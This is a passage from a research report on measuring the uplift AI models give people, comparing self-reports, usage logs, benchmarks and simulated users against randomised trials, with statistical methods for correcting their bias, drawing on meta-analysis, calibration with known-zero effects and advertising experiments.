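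Anthropic notes that randomised trials have usually found savings smaller than 80%, including 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and sometimes losses. Those trials covered other tasks and often earlier models, so the differences don't strictly measure how far the 80% estimate misses, but they are all in the same direction.

METR (2026) tried a similar method on 5,305 sessions in which seven of its technical staff used Claude Code, a programming agent, in January 2026. From the logs, METR estimated that AI had made them between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on those tasks. It checked the judging model against 34 human estimates, mostly by staff looking at their own sessions. The model's figures were typically within a factor of two to three of the human ones, and more often above them than below. But the human figures were also guesses, since nobody had done the work unaided, so this check compared one cheap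 estimate with another. When several staff members estimated their own speed-up at the end of the day, every answer was below the figure from the logs. Self-reports have proved too high, which is a reason to expect the log-based estimates to be even further off. METR lists validation against a randomised trial as future work.

Logs may be more reliable for trends than for levels. Epoch AI, a research group, had three language models estimate the unaided effort behind 7,524 changes to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The models ranked the changes similarly, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98, but on the median change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with more than 24 hours of estimated unaided effort rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. A model that always doubled the true hours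 would inflate both percentages but would still show an increase. Epoch AI has no true times to check the estimates against, and treats its results as an upper bound on time saved.

#### When AI changes the tasks

Even perfect guesses about unaided time would usually overstate the benefit, because AI changes which tasks people take on. METR (2026) gives the example of a software engineer who takes one hour to write a document and five hours to write a code change. If the engineer splits an eight-hour day equally between the two, they finish four documents and four-fifths of a code change. If AI then cuts the time for a code change to one hour and the engineer still splits the day equally, they finish four documents and four code changes.

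The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the speed-up estimated from the logs is 3. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours, so a trial that fixed the old list of tasks would measure a speed-up of 8 ÷ 4.8, or about 1.7. The value of the work rises by a factor between these two, about 2.2 if value is the square root of the product of documents and code changes. All three figures are correct, but they measure different quantities. The difference between 3 and 1.7 comes from a change of estimand, so an analyst would be wrong to treat it as error in the logs.

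METR's ordering of the three figures assumes that people know how much AI speeds up each task and divide their time accordingly. METR acknowledges that the ordering can fail when they don't, and the developers in its first trial clearly didn't know. Still, the effect looks large in practice. In a sample of eight code changes, one staff member judged that work making up about 47% of the estimated unaided time would never have been done without AI.

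Logs also contain only the work for which people chose to use AI. Someone who codes four times as fast for half the day and spends the other half in meetings is only 2.5 times as productive overall. However, METR's first trial may understate uplift for people who run several agents at once, because its developers completed one task at a time. The staff member with the largest speed-up in the logs ran more than two agents at once on average. Part of any gap between the logs and the trial could therefore come from the trial's design.

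### Benchmark scores

A benchmark score can overstate how much people get from a model, because they may leave out necessary details or ignore a correct answer. It can also understate it, because people may ask follow-up questions, combine several models and catch mistakes. In the computer-based biology study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone usually outscored the novices using them.

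Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) traced this loss step by step in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Between August and October 2024, they randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly web search. Participants read medical scenarios written by doctors, chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they thought relevant. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and to simulated patients who consulted the models.

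| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated users with a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real users with a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group named a relevant condition more often than the people with models. Its odds of success were 1.76 times as high, which implies an uplift of about −13 points. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing a course of action. So models that named a relevant condition 95% of the time on their own made people worse at naming one. A benchmark has no control group, and here its score did not even indicate whether the uplift was positive or negative.

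The transcripts show that in conversation with real people, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of cases, partly because users left out symptoms. Users were then only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions. The average conversation offered 2.2 conditions, of which 34% were correct, and 39% of the conditions that users finally listed were correct.

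Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 related questions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. In several cases, models scored above 80% while users succeeded less than 20% of the time, and across the scenarios MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with users' success. The lack of correlation is a bigger obstacle to calibration than the size of the gap, because a constant 50-point error would be easy to subtract, while a score that doesn't vary with the outcome gives no basis for a correction. The evidence comes from only ten scenarios and three models that are now old, and three models are too few to show whether a higher-scoring model helps people more.

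The result is similar but milder for general knowledge questions. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) drew 396 questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning from MMLU, a widely used benchmark. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or a small version of Llama 3.1. When the researchers tested the models in the standard way, allowing only a single letter as the answer, the scores differed from users' accuracy by 21 points on average. Letting the models answer freely, as a chatbot would, reduced the gap to 10 points and added almost nothing to the cost of testing.

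The direction of the error depended on the model. People using GPT-4o did worse than the model alone on 57% of the questions and better on 15%. With the weaker Llama model, they did worse on 39% and better on 44%, partly because it made more mistakes for them to catch. As a result, the 25-point gap between the two models alone shrank to between 5 and 9 points when people used them. A correction learned from a weak model could therefore have the wrong sign for a strong one.

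Across questions, the models' accuracy correlated with users' accuracy at about 0.45. If users had reproduced the models' performance, the correlation would have been around 0.9, even with the noise in the data. The models' accuracy correlated at only about 0.27 with users' improvement over working alone, which is the closest measure of uplift here.

Red-team findings are harder still to convert into uplift. Specialists try to get harmful help from a model, and the result is often a judgement or a set of examples instead of a number. They may get more from the model than a novice would, or miss what a persistent user would find in a month, so their findings could overstate or understate uplift. No published study seems to compare red-team findings with a trial of the same model. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) describes the same difficulty for safety evaluations in general.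 Showing that a model can spot errors planted in published laboratory protocols does not directly show that it can help someone whose own experiment has failed.

### Simulated users

If benchmarks miss because nobody is using the model, an obvious remedy is to have a second model play the user. In the medical study, simulated patients' scores for naming conditions were closer to real users' scores than those of the models alone, but they were still at least 26 points too high. Their scores for the course of action were at least 13 points too high.

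Subtracting those gaps would not have made predictions for individual scenarios much better. If simulated users differed from real ones by a constant amount, real success would rise by one point for every one-point rise in simulated success. Bean and colleagues found slopes of only 0.20 to 0.33 for choosing the course of action, depending on the model, and slopes close to zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. The simulated users were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right course of action or none did.

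That uniformity appears elsewhere too. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 language models could predict the spread of answers that groups of people gave in 20 existing datasets. A score of 100 meant a perfect match, and 0 meant no better than assuming that every answer was equally common. The best model scored 40.8, most scored below 20, and ten scored below zero. Training models to follow instructions improved their predictions where people mostly agree and worsened them where people differ. The test used single multiple-choice questions, so the scores don't directly measure how well a model can play a user in a long conversation.

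*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated users in conversations with a customer-service agent running on GPT-4o. Both groups brought the same 18 shopping requests, such as returning an order. The tasks were divided into six levels of difficulty, based on how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with a simulated user, from never to always. With participants in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The simulated average over the six levels was 50% by construction, so the overall gap was only about 5 points, but the gaps at the individual levels averaged 15.1 points, ignoring their sign. With real users, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on those where it had succeeded in 60% of simulated runs.

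Some of the error on the hardest tasks may be due to chance. If simulated users succeed at a task 20% of the time, five attempts in a row will all fail about a third of the time, and the researchers would then have counted the task as impossible. Chance does not readily explain the overestimate on the moderately difficult tasks, although with three tasks per level neither figure is precise. In any case, subtracting the overall gap of 5 points would make the estimate for the hardest tasks worse.

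The error also depends on who the users are and which model imitates them. It averaged 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Across all 115 of the benchmark's retail tasks, changing only the model that played the user moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An analyst who corrects a simulation against a trial therefore has to keep the same simulator or measure the error again.

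#### Training the simulator on real conversations

Researchers can also try to make a simulator more realistic instead of correcting its results. Chang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on real users' conversations about 60% of their questions and tested it on the other 40%. The table shows how well each method predicted real users' accuracy on that 40%.

| Method | Correlation, GPT-4o | Average error, GPT-4o | Correlation, Llama | Average error, Llama |
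|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, free answers | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| Simulated user, untrained | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| Simulated user, trained | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Training clearly helped. The untrained simulator failed to reproduce human mistakes, so it greatly overestimated users' accuracy. Its correlations were also lower than those from asking the model the question directly, which takes much less compute. Even after training, the simulator beat direct questioning only slightly for Llama. The unseen questions came from the same subjects as the training questions, and the conversations involved the same two models and the same pool of participants. The test therefore shows that training carries over to new questions, but not whether it carries over to a new model.

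Researchers now have more human data for testing simulated users. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) compares them with 483 human customer-service conversations and with larger collections on mathematics, writing and general assistance. But an uplift estimate also depends on how people would do without the model, which a realistic simulation of someone using AI doesn't show. That requires either human data or a simulation of someone working unaided.

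### The errors side by side

The rows below for benchmarks and simulated users compare the estimate with how well people performed when they had AI. The other rows are about uplift itself.

| Cheap estimate | Direction of error | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reported time saved | Too high | 39 points | METR's first trial |
| Users compared with non-users | Probably too high | Unknown | No trial; *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* |
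| Forecasts of laboratory success | Too high | About 16 points (8 to 25) | Parry and colleagues |
| Time saved, from logs | Probably too high | Unknown; the judge is typically within 2 to 3 times human estimates | No trial; METR |
| Models alone, medical scenarios | Too high | Over 60 points for conditions, over 12 for course of action | Bean and colleagues |
| Models alone, MMLU questions | Varies with the model | 10 to 21 points on average | Chang and colleagues |
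| Red-team findings | Unknown | Unknown | No trial |
| Simulated patients | Too high | At least 26 points for conditions, 13 for course of action | Bean and colleagues |
| Simulated customers | Too low on the hardest tasks, too high on moderate ones | 15 points on average | Seshadri and colleagues |
| Simulated users, MMLU questions | Too high before training | 19 to 23 points per question before training, 15 to 17 after | Chang and colleagues |

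## Correcting a bias with a handful of trials

So far, trials have measured the gap between estimate and trial result once for self-reported time savings (39 points) and once for forecasts of laboratory success (about 16 points). An analyst can subtract a single gap from a new estimate, but can't tell from it how different the next gap might be. If several trials had checked the same method, an analyst could estimate both its average error and how much the error varies. Even with many trials, that variation would limit how precise a corrected estimate could be.

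### A model of the gap

Suppose researchers have run K reference trials, each on a different AI model, and have applied the same cheap method to all K models. Write x for the cheap estimate, θ for the true uplift, b for the true gap and e for noise. In each case,

x = θ + b + e.

The model assumes that the true gaps come from a normal distribution. Its mean, μ, is the method's average error, and its standard deviation, γ, is the spread of the gaps. Nobody can observe b directly, because the trial result y = θ + u contains noise of its own, u. Subtracting the trial result from the cheap estimate gives the measured gap:

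d = x − y = b + e − u.

Subtracting a trial's result from the estimate for the same trial cancels out the true uplift. Trials that found very different amounts of uplift can therefore contribute to the same correction, as long as the gap between estimate and result does not depend on the amount of uplift.

For a new model without a trial, the corrected estimate is the cheap estimate minus the average measured gap. Its error has three parts:

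error = (new model's gap − μ) + (μ − average measured gap) + noise in the new cheap estimate.

These parts are independent, so their variances add up. The 95% prediction interval is

corrected estimate ± t × √(γ² + SE² + s²),

where SE is the standard error of the average gap and s is the standard error of the new cheap estimate. The multiplier t replaces the usual 1.96 because γ is itself an estimate. If the K gaps contain almost no noise, t comes from Student's t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

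Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed an interval of this form for combining medical studies. Meta-analyses usually report a confidence interval for the average effect, which can be narrow even when the effect varies widely between studies, but someone applying the research needs the range for the next case. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, illustrate the difference with seven trials of an antidepressant. On average, the drug improved scores on a 60-point depression scale by 3.6 points more than a placebo, with a confidence interval of 2.2 to 5.0. The widest of their prediction intervals for a similar new study runs from an improvement of 8.1 points to a worsening of 0.9.

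Such an interval depends on exchangeability, which means that before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect a larger gap in one case than in another. This may or may not hold for newer AI models.

### An invented example

Suppose four trials have checked a cheap method. We measure uplift on the log-odds scale, as the natural logarithm of the odds ratio, so zero means no uplift. Subtracting on this scale is the same as dividing odds ratios, so if the cheap estimate is 1.1 higher than the trial's, it overstates the odds ratio by a factor of e^1.1, or about 3. We first assume that all the studies are large enough for their noise to be negligible.

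The four gaps are 0.9, 1.4, 0.3 and 1.8. Their mean is 1.1 and their standard deviation is 0.65. For a new model, the cheap method gives 2.0, an odds ratio of 7.4. The corrected estimate is 2.0 − 1.1 = 0.9, an odds ratio of 2.5, and its 95% prediction interval is

0.9 ± 3.18 × 0.65 × √(1 + 1/4) = 0.9 ± 2.3.

The range for the log odds ratio is −1.4 to 3.2, which corresponds to odds ratios from 0.25 to 25. If 10% of people succeed at the task unaided, between 3% and 73% might succeed with the model.

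The table shows how the interval would change with more or fewer trials, if the gaps always had the same mean and standard deviation.

| Trials | Multiplier t | 95% interval, log-odds | 95% interval, odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | −9.2 to 11.0 | 0.0001 to 59,000 |
| 3 | 4.30 | −2.3 to 4.1 | 0.10 to 62 |
| 4 | 3.18 | −1.4 to 3.2 | 0.25 to 25 |
| 10 | 2.26 | −0.64 to 2.44 | 0.53 to 11 |
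| 30 | 2.05 | −0.45 to 2.25 | 0.64 to 9.5 |
| Unlimited | 1.96 | −0.37 to 2.17 | 0.69 to 8.8 |

The first few trials narrow the interval most. Going from four to ten narrows it by a third, but going from thirty to an unlimited number narrows it by only 6%. More trials improve the estimates of μ and γ, and a larger survey or more benchmark runs would reduce the noise in the new cheap estimate. But we still wouldn't know how far the new model's own gap is from the average, so the uncertainty can't fall below about 1.96 × γ either way.

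A consistent method is therefore more useful than one that is right on average. If a method always overstated the odds ratio by a factor of exactly ten, one precise trial would be enough to correct it. A method with an average gap of zero and a γ of 0.65 has no average bias to correct, but its estimates would still be uncertain by a factor of 3.6 either way. To predict an odds ratio to within a factor of two, a method needs a γ below about 0.35 with unlimited trials, or below about 0.2 with four. An analyst can try to reduce γ by choosing a more consistent method or by using features of the models to explain part of the variation.

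The floor looks less discouraging when compared with the precision of real trials. Active Site's result for completing all three core laboratory tasks has a standard error of 0.69 on the log-odds scale. If γ were 0.65 and both μ and γ were known exactly, a corrected cheap estimate would be slightly more precise. But Active Site's result is imprecise because so few people finished the core tasks. On a task at which half of people succeed, a trial with 19 people per group would be as precise as the corrected estimate.

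The trials described so far do not provide four comparable gaps in uplift for any cheap method, so the 0.65 is only an illustration. LaLonde's fully adjusted CPS estimates give two real gaps, −$1,691 for men and $190 for women. Their standard deviation is $1,330, and the formula puts the gap for a third group within about $20,700 of their average. That margin is several times the trainees' annual earnings, so two gaps are almost useless for predicting a third.

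### Noise in the trials

Measured gaps differ from one another partly because the true gaps differ and partly because of noise. On average,

variance of the measured gaps = γ² + noise variance,

where the noise variance includes noise from both the trial and the cheap estimate. The raw standard deviation therefore tends to overstate γ. Higgins and colleagues warn for the same reason against reading the range of future effects off a histogram of observed results. The usual remedy is to subtract the average noise variance from the variance of the measured gaps.

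The same four gaps have a variance of 0.42. If each trial were as precise as Active Site's comparison for growing cells, which has a standard error of 0.34, the estimate of γ² would be 0.42 − 0.11 = 0.31, so γ would be about 0.55 instead of 0.65.

Now suppose that each trial was as noisy as Active Site's result for the core tasks. Noise alone would typically produce a standard deviation of 0.69, more than the 0.65 observed. The subtraction gives a negative number, so the analyst has to set γ to zero. The prediction interval then runs from −0.2 to 2.0, less than half as wide as the interval from perfectly precise trials, so noisier trials appear to give a more precise prediction.

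An estimate of zero for γ isn't evidence that the gap is constant. With four such trials, a 95% confidence interval for γ runs from 0 to about 2.3. Even with no noise, it would run from 0.37 to 2.4. The prediction interval doesn't show this uncertainty. *Report tau or exp(tau) rather than tau-squared in random-effects meta-analyses* (2026) recommends publishing an interval for the spread alongside it.

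Higgins and colleagues partly allow for it by using K − 2 degrees of freedom, which they call a compromise. For the four gaps without noise, this would widen the prediction interval to −2.2 to 4.0. They see advantages in a Bayesian analysis, which starts from a stated range of plausible values for γ and updates it with the data. But with few studies, the answer can depend heavily on that starting range.

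Mátrai and colleagues compared the available non-Bayesian methods in 3,024 simulated scenarios. When the true spread was small, the methods often estimated it as zero, and the resulting intervals frequently left out much of the true range. In one scenario with a larger spread and only five studies, the best method's intervals included 95% of the true effects on average, but about 60% of the intervals included more than 99% and a few included only 20% to 60%. So a 95% interval based on five trials is usually wider than necessary and occasionally far too narrow, and the analyst can't tell which.

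### When nothing is known about the bias

The correction so far has relied on trials to reveal the size of the gaps. Gerber, Green and Kaplan (2004), in *The illusion of learning from observational research*, considered the opposite extreme, in which a researcher knows nothing about the bias of an observational study (one without random assignment). Achen, in *RCTs versus Observational Research*, sets out their argument in a simple form. A trial and an observational study estimate the same effect, and the researcher wants to average the two results. The observational result should receive a weight of

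trial's noise variance ÷ (trial's noise variance + observational noise variance + variance of the bias).

The last term measures the researcher's uncertainty about the bias. If they expect a particular bias on average, they subtract it first.

For example, suppose the trial has a standard error of 0.69, as in Active Site's main result, and the observational study is much larger, with a standard error of 0.1. If the researcher is certain that the observational study is unbiased, it gets 98% of the weight. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.65, the weight falls to 52%, and with a standard deviation of 2 it falls to 11%. As the uncertainty about the bias grows without limit, the weight falls to zero, however many people the observational study includes.

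For an AI model without a trial, we have only the cheap estimate, so if the bias of that estimate could be anything, the uplift could be too.

Chen, Zhang and Ye (2021), in *Minimax Rates and Adaptivity in Combining Experimental and Observational Data*, study a bias that is fixed but unknown. A researcher can compare the trial result with the observational one, pool them if they are close, and use only the trial if they are far apart. This can greatly reduce the average error when the bias is small, even if the researcher didn't know that beforehand. But without strong prior knowledge about the size of the bias, no method can in general give a valid confidence interval much shorter than the trial's alone, even if the combined estimate is more accurate.

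One reply to Gerber and colleagues is that researchers always have some beliefs about an effect and its bias. Pepinsky (2018), in *Bias, Learning, and Observational Research*, describes an argument for this that he developed with Andrew Little. Researchers with no such beliefs would find a huge positive result no more surprising than a zero. Real researchers would be surprised, so they do have beliefs, and they can include them in the calculation. This is a fair objection to the extreme case of total ignorance. An analyst of AI self-reports, for instance, can reasonably rule out that developers overestimate their speed a thousandfold.

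It is harder to know whether such beliefs are accurate. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance*, a 2023 paper on monitoring vaccine safety, reports from experience that people severely underestimate bias, especially in studies they designed themselves. A developer estimating the bias of its own uplift measurements could easily make the same mistake. An overconfident belief about γ is dangerous because it produces a narrow interval that readers could mistake for a finding.

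Achen objects that Gerber and colleagues treat trials as unbiased. A trial of letters to Republican primary voters in Michigan may be a poor guide to the letters' effect on Democrats in a Louisiana general election. Achen adds a variance for this kind of error to the trial's noise, which shifts weight back to the observational study. If he assumes that the observational study is unbiased and that the trial's relevance is wholly unknown, the trial gets no weight. He considers that conclusion just as misleading as Gerber and colleagues' original one.

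The same applies to the gap model. If the trials misrepresent ordinary use, as METR's second trial probably did, subtracting the average gap makes the cheap estimates match the trial results rather than the true uplift.

### Calibrating on effects known to be zero

In *The Illusion of Learning from Observational Data*, Wu, Salazar and colleagues (2026) ask whether data can replace beliefs about the bias. They consider one trial and many observational studies of the same effect, each with its own bias, and prove four theorems under different assumptions.

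Gerber and colleagues show that if every amount of bias is equally plausible, observational studies add nothing, however many there are.

If the biases are known to average zero, the disagreement among the studies shows how widely the biases vary. Each study then gets a weight of 1 ÷ (noise variance + γ²), and the error of the combined estimate shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate. Wu and colleagues think there is usually no reason to believe the biases cancel out.

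If the researcher must also estimate the average bias from the same data, the observational studies again add nothing. Suppose the trial gives 1 and the observational studies average 3. The best estimate of the average bias is 2, and subtracting it from 3 returns the trial's result of 1. Yet the standard formula gives a smaller standard error than the trial alone, as if the observational studies had confirmed the trial. An analyst of AI uplift would make this mistake by using one trial to correct several cheap estimates for a model and then counting the corrected estimates as further evidence about that model.

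The final theorem adds calibration studies, which apply the observational method to something whose true effect is known to be zero. Any effect they find must be bias or noise, so the researcher can use them to estimate μ and γ, then subtract μ from the observational results and combine those results with the trial. With enough observational and calibration studies, the error shrinks towards zero.

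This result is consistent with the floor in the gap model because the theorem assumes many observational studies of the same effect, whose separate biases average out. A new AI model usually has only one cheap estimate of each kind, and asking more developers the same question would repeat the same bias. Combining self-reports, forecasts and usage logs might help, but each has its own μ and γ, and they may share errors such as general optimism about AI.

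#### The water-use example

Wu and colleagues tested the method on data from a field experiment near Atlanta in 2007. A water utility sent some households water-saving tips and a letter comparing their use with that of other households. About 11,700 randomly chosen households received this mailing, and about 71,800 received nothing. The outcome was water use in the summer of 2008.

The researchers divided the data into 100 parts and kept one as a small randomised trial. They turned each of the other 99 into an observational study by reweighting the households so that, for example, those that had used more water in the past were more likely to have received the letter. They deliberately ignored this difference when estimating the letter's effect. For calibration, they invented a fake letter, assigned it by the same rule and compared the households that "received" it with the rest. The fake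 letter could not have changed anyone's water use, so any difference had to be bias or noise.

| Method | Estimated effect on water use | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Full experiment | −0.48 | −0.86 to −0.10 |
| Small trial alone | −1.40 | −4.89 to 2.08 |
| Small trial and observational studies, bias estimated from the same data | −1.40 | −1.84 to −0.97 |
| Small trial and observational studies, bias estimated from the fake letters | −0.58 | −0.90 to −0.27 |

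The third row shows the false confidence that the theorem predicts. Its estimate is the same as the small trial's, but its interval is about an eighth as wide and doesn't overlap the full experiment's. The fake letters bring the estimate close to the full experiment's.

This is a favourable test, because Wu and colleagues created the bias themselves and gave the fake letters exactly the same one. In real use, a researcher has to argue that the biases in the calibration studies and the observational studies come from the same population, and Wu and colleagues stress that their method depends on this.

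Their formulas also work better with many calibration studies than with a handful. To estimate γ², they divide by the number of calibration studies, K, instead of K − 1. With 99 studies this hardly matters, but for the four invented gaps it would give a γ of 0.56 instead of 0.65. Their interval also treats the estimates of μ and γ as exact. If there are as many calibration studies as observational ones, and both are equally noisy, allowing for the error in μ alone would make the interval about 40% wider.

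#### Known zeros in medicine

Known-zero calibration needs no reference trials, so researchers can collect dozens of calibration cases instead of a handful. Known zeros also have no trial noise. The vaccine safety paper describes lists of 50 to 100 outcomes that a treatment should not affect. For swine flu vaccines it used 93, including bruised toes and hepatitis C. If vaccinated people appear to have more bruised toes, the cause is presumably a difference in who gets vaccinated or who visits a doctor.

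*Psychological stress documentation and subsequent risk of chronic inflammatory skin diseases* (2026) shows why the spread of biases matters as well as their average. It used health records to compare people with and without documented stress, and included 22 outcomes that stress should not affect. The average bias was an apparent 2% increase in risk, so subtracting it alone would have changed almost nothing. But the biases varied enough that ten of the 22 outcomes had a statistically significant association with stress. After calibration, none of the 22 did, and neither did any of the eight skin diseases under study.

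### What a known zero could be for AI

Wu and colleagues give two examples that suggest how to find an effect known to be zero when there is no list of irrelevant diseases. To check an observational estimate of how far phone calls raise voter turnout, researchers can phone people about something unrelated to the election. If those who answer are more likely to vote than similar people who received no call, the difference is bias. In a large study of hormone therapy, women who took their pills faithfully had lower mortality than women who did not, even when the pills were placebos, so the hormones can't explain the difference.

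For self-reports, the equivalent of a placebo would be an assistant that adds nothing to the tools people already have. For example, researchers could give developers a chatbot that only returns ordinary search results and ask how much time it saved. But the developers might notice that the assistant is useless, and it might waste their time, which would make the true effect negative.

A cleaner option is to present the same model under two version names and ask users how much more productive the "new" one makes them. The true difference is zero, apart from any effect of the name. This would calibrate estimates of the change between versions, but not of uplift over having no AI.

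Usage logs offer the most practical test case in which the true time saving is known to be zero. A language model reads the record of a task that someone completed without AI and guesses how long it would take unaided. The estimated saving is the guess minus the recorded time, so it should be zero. Anthropic ran a test close to this when it compared Claude's guesses with recorded times for 1,000 software tasks, provided the developers had worked without AI. Repeating the comparison in many occupations would show how much the bias varies between them.

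Forecasts are harder to calibrate this way. Forecasters who know that both groups in a trial have the same tools will predict no difference, so their predictions won't show how optimistic they are when the tools differ. The method works only if whoever produces the estimate doesn't know that the effect is zero.

A known zero also can't reveal an error that grows with the effect. Suppose developers always report double their true time saving. They would correctly report no saving from a useless tool, so the calibration would find no bias, but they would report 40% for a tool that saves 20%. For this reason, *Assessing the effectiveness of empirical calibration under different bias scenarios* (2022) describes a procedure for correcting confidence intervals that also uses positive controls, which are cases with a known, nonzero effect. For AI, a reference trial that found substantial uplift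 could serve as a positive control, and even one or two would help show whether a correction learned from known zeros applies to useful models.

Known zeros may be most valuable when researchers can pair them with a particular estimate. Wu and colleagues describe calibration studies that have the same bias as one observational study. They combine the paired measurement with the average from all the calibration studies, giving the average more weight when the paired measurement is noisier. Suppose a survey asks developers about a real model and a placebo, the same bias affects both answers, and γ is 0.65. If the placebo question measures the bias with a standard error of 0.3, the remaining uncertainty about the bias has a standard deviation of only 0.27. This is below the floor because the placebo question measures the bias in the new case itself. The difficult assumption is that developers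 exaggerate equally about a placebo and a model they admire.

### Learning a correction from individual people

The gap model uses each trial as a single data point. Kallus, Puli and Shalit (2018), in *Removing Hidden Confounding by Experimental Grounding*, instead use the individual people within one trial to learn how the bias varies with their characteristics. They have a large observational dataset that covers everyone of interest and a small trial that covers only some of them. The method has four steps:

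1. In the observational data, estimate the difference between treated and untreated people with the same characteristics. This estimate may be biased.
2. In the trial, calculate a rough effect for each person. If half the participants received the treatment, it is twice the outcome for a treated person and minus twice the outcome for an untreated one. Each figure is very noisy, but on average they equal the true effect.
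3. Subtract the observational estimate from each rough effect, and fit a straight-line relation between the result and people's characteristics. This relation is the correction.
4. Add the correction to the observational estimate for everyone, including kinds of people who were not in the trial.

Extending the correction to people outside the trial can be safer than extending an effect estimated from the trial alone, because the effect may follow a complicated curve while the bias follows a straight line. Kallus and colleagues show this in a simulation where the trial covers values of a characteristic from −1 to 1 and the observational data extend to about ±3. Their method recovers both the curved effect and the straight-line bias reasonably well outside the trial's range.

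The error in the corrected estimate provably vanishes with enough data if three conditions hold. The observational data must include the kinds of people in the trial. The correction must be linear, or have some other simple form that the researcher has chosen correctly. Taking part in the trial must not change how people respond. If the observational data are unbiased, the correction is close to zero and does little harm.

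Kallus and colleagues also tested the method on 4,218 pupils from an experiment in Tennessee that randomly assigned children to small or regular classes. They used between 10% and 50% of the rural and inner-city pupils as the trial. To create a biased observational dataset, they removed the higher-scoring half of the remaining pupils in small classes, which made small classes look worse than they were. This dataset also included suburban and other urban pupils, who were not in the trial. The combined method consistently predicted effects more accurately than standard methods using either dataset alone. As in the water-use example, the researchers created the bias themselves, and they applied the same rule to pupils inside and outside the trial's population. This makes the correction easier to extend than it might be with natural bias.

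For AI uplift, the method could use far more of the information in a single trial. METR's first trial, for instance, recorded developers' forecasts for each of 246 tasks. An analyst could estimate how the forecasting error varies with the type of task or the developer's experience, and then correct forecasts for a different mix of tasks. Having only 16 developers would still limit what the analyst could learn about differences between people. The straight-line relation also omits unexplained variation, so if a new group's bias departed from the line, the interval around its correction would be too narrow.

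Extending the correction to a new AI model takes trials of several models, which again leaves the analyst with only a handful of data points. Kallus and colleagues require the trial to contain variation in every characteristic that the correction depends on. If everyone in the AI group used the same model, the data cannot show how the gap changes with the model's abilities, even if thousands of people took part.

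## Predicting a trial's result from features of the model

To learn how uplift changes from one model to the next, an analyst can treat each trial as a single data point, consisting of the measured uplift and features that are also available for untested models, such as benchmark scores. The analyst fits a line to the tested models, as described earlier for benchmark scores, and uses it to predict what a trial of an untested model would find. The remaining variation around the line replaces the spread of the gaps and limits the predictions in the same way.

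Advertising researchers have taken this approach furthest, because online platforms have run so many trials. They turned to it after a large attempt to correct data on individual users failed.

### Adjusting data on individual users

An online platform can measure an ad campaign's effect by hiding the ads from a random control group. Advertisers are often reluctant, because the hidden ads might have brought in customers. The usual alternative is to compare users who saw an ad with users who did not. But platforms auction each ad space and favour ads that the user seems likely to respond to, so the people who see an ad might have bought more even without it.

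Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, tested whether very detailed data could remove this selection bias. They used 663 Facebook experiments with a median of 7.3 million users, and more than 5,000 features per user, including age, interests, recent purchases and Facebook's own prediction of how the user would respond. They set the control groups aside and compared users who had seen the ads with eligible users who had not. They adjusted this comparison using either propensity score matching or double machine learning, which predicts who will see the ad and who will buy, and uses both predictions in the adjustment.

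The table gives the median lift. Lift is the number of extra actions the ads caused, as a percentage of the number the same users would have taken without the ads.

| Action | Trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as filling a shopping cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

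Double machine learning did better, but its estimates still differed significantly from the trial's in about three-quarters of cases. It reduced the bias of the raw comparison about four times out of five, though seldom by enough. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Whether someone sees an ad depends on details of each auction that platforms do not usually keep. LaLonde's economists had the same problem, and thousands of extra variables did not solve it here.

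### One row per campaign

In later work, the same researchers stopped trying to remove the bias user by user. Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2026), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, used the trials as training examples instead. They had 998 experiments from Meta's platforms, most of which measured several actions, such as page views and purchases. Counting each action separately gave 2,226 results, which they call trials. The method works as follows:

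1. For each trial, use the control group to calculate how many extra actions the ads caused per dollar spent. This is the quantity to predict.
2. Describe each campaign by features that require no control group. The advertiser's industry, the target audience and the bidding strategy are known in advance. Other features become known only afterwards, such as the share of targeted users who saw the ad, the share who bought, and the number of "last-click conversions", meaning purchases within a set time after a click on the ad.
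3. Train a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the effect from these features.
4. Check its predictions on trials left out of the training data.
5. Apply it to campaigns that had no control group.

Gordon and colleagues measure accuracy on the left-out trials with

R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions ÷ squared error from always predicting the average).

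An R² of 1 means the predictions were perfect, and 0 means they were no better than predicting the average every time. R² is negative if they were worse than that.

| Information used | R² |
|---|---|
| Features known in advance | 0.35 |
| The same, plus the share of targeted users who bought | 0.46 |
| The same, plus last-click conversions within seven days | 0.85 |
| All features | 0.88 |
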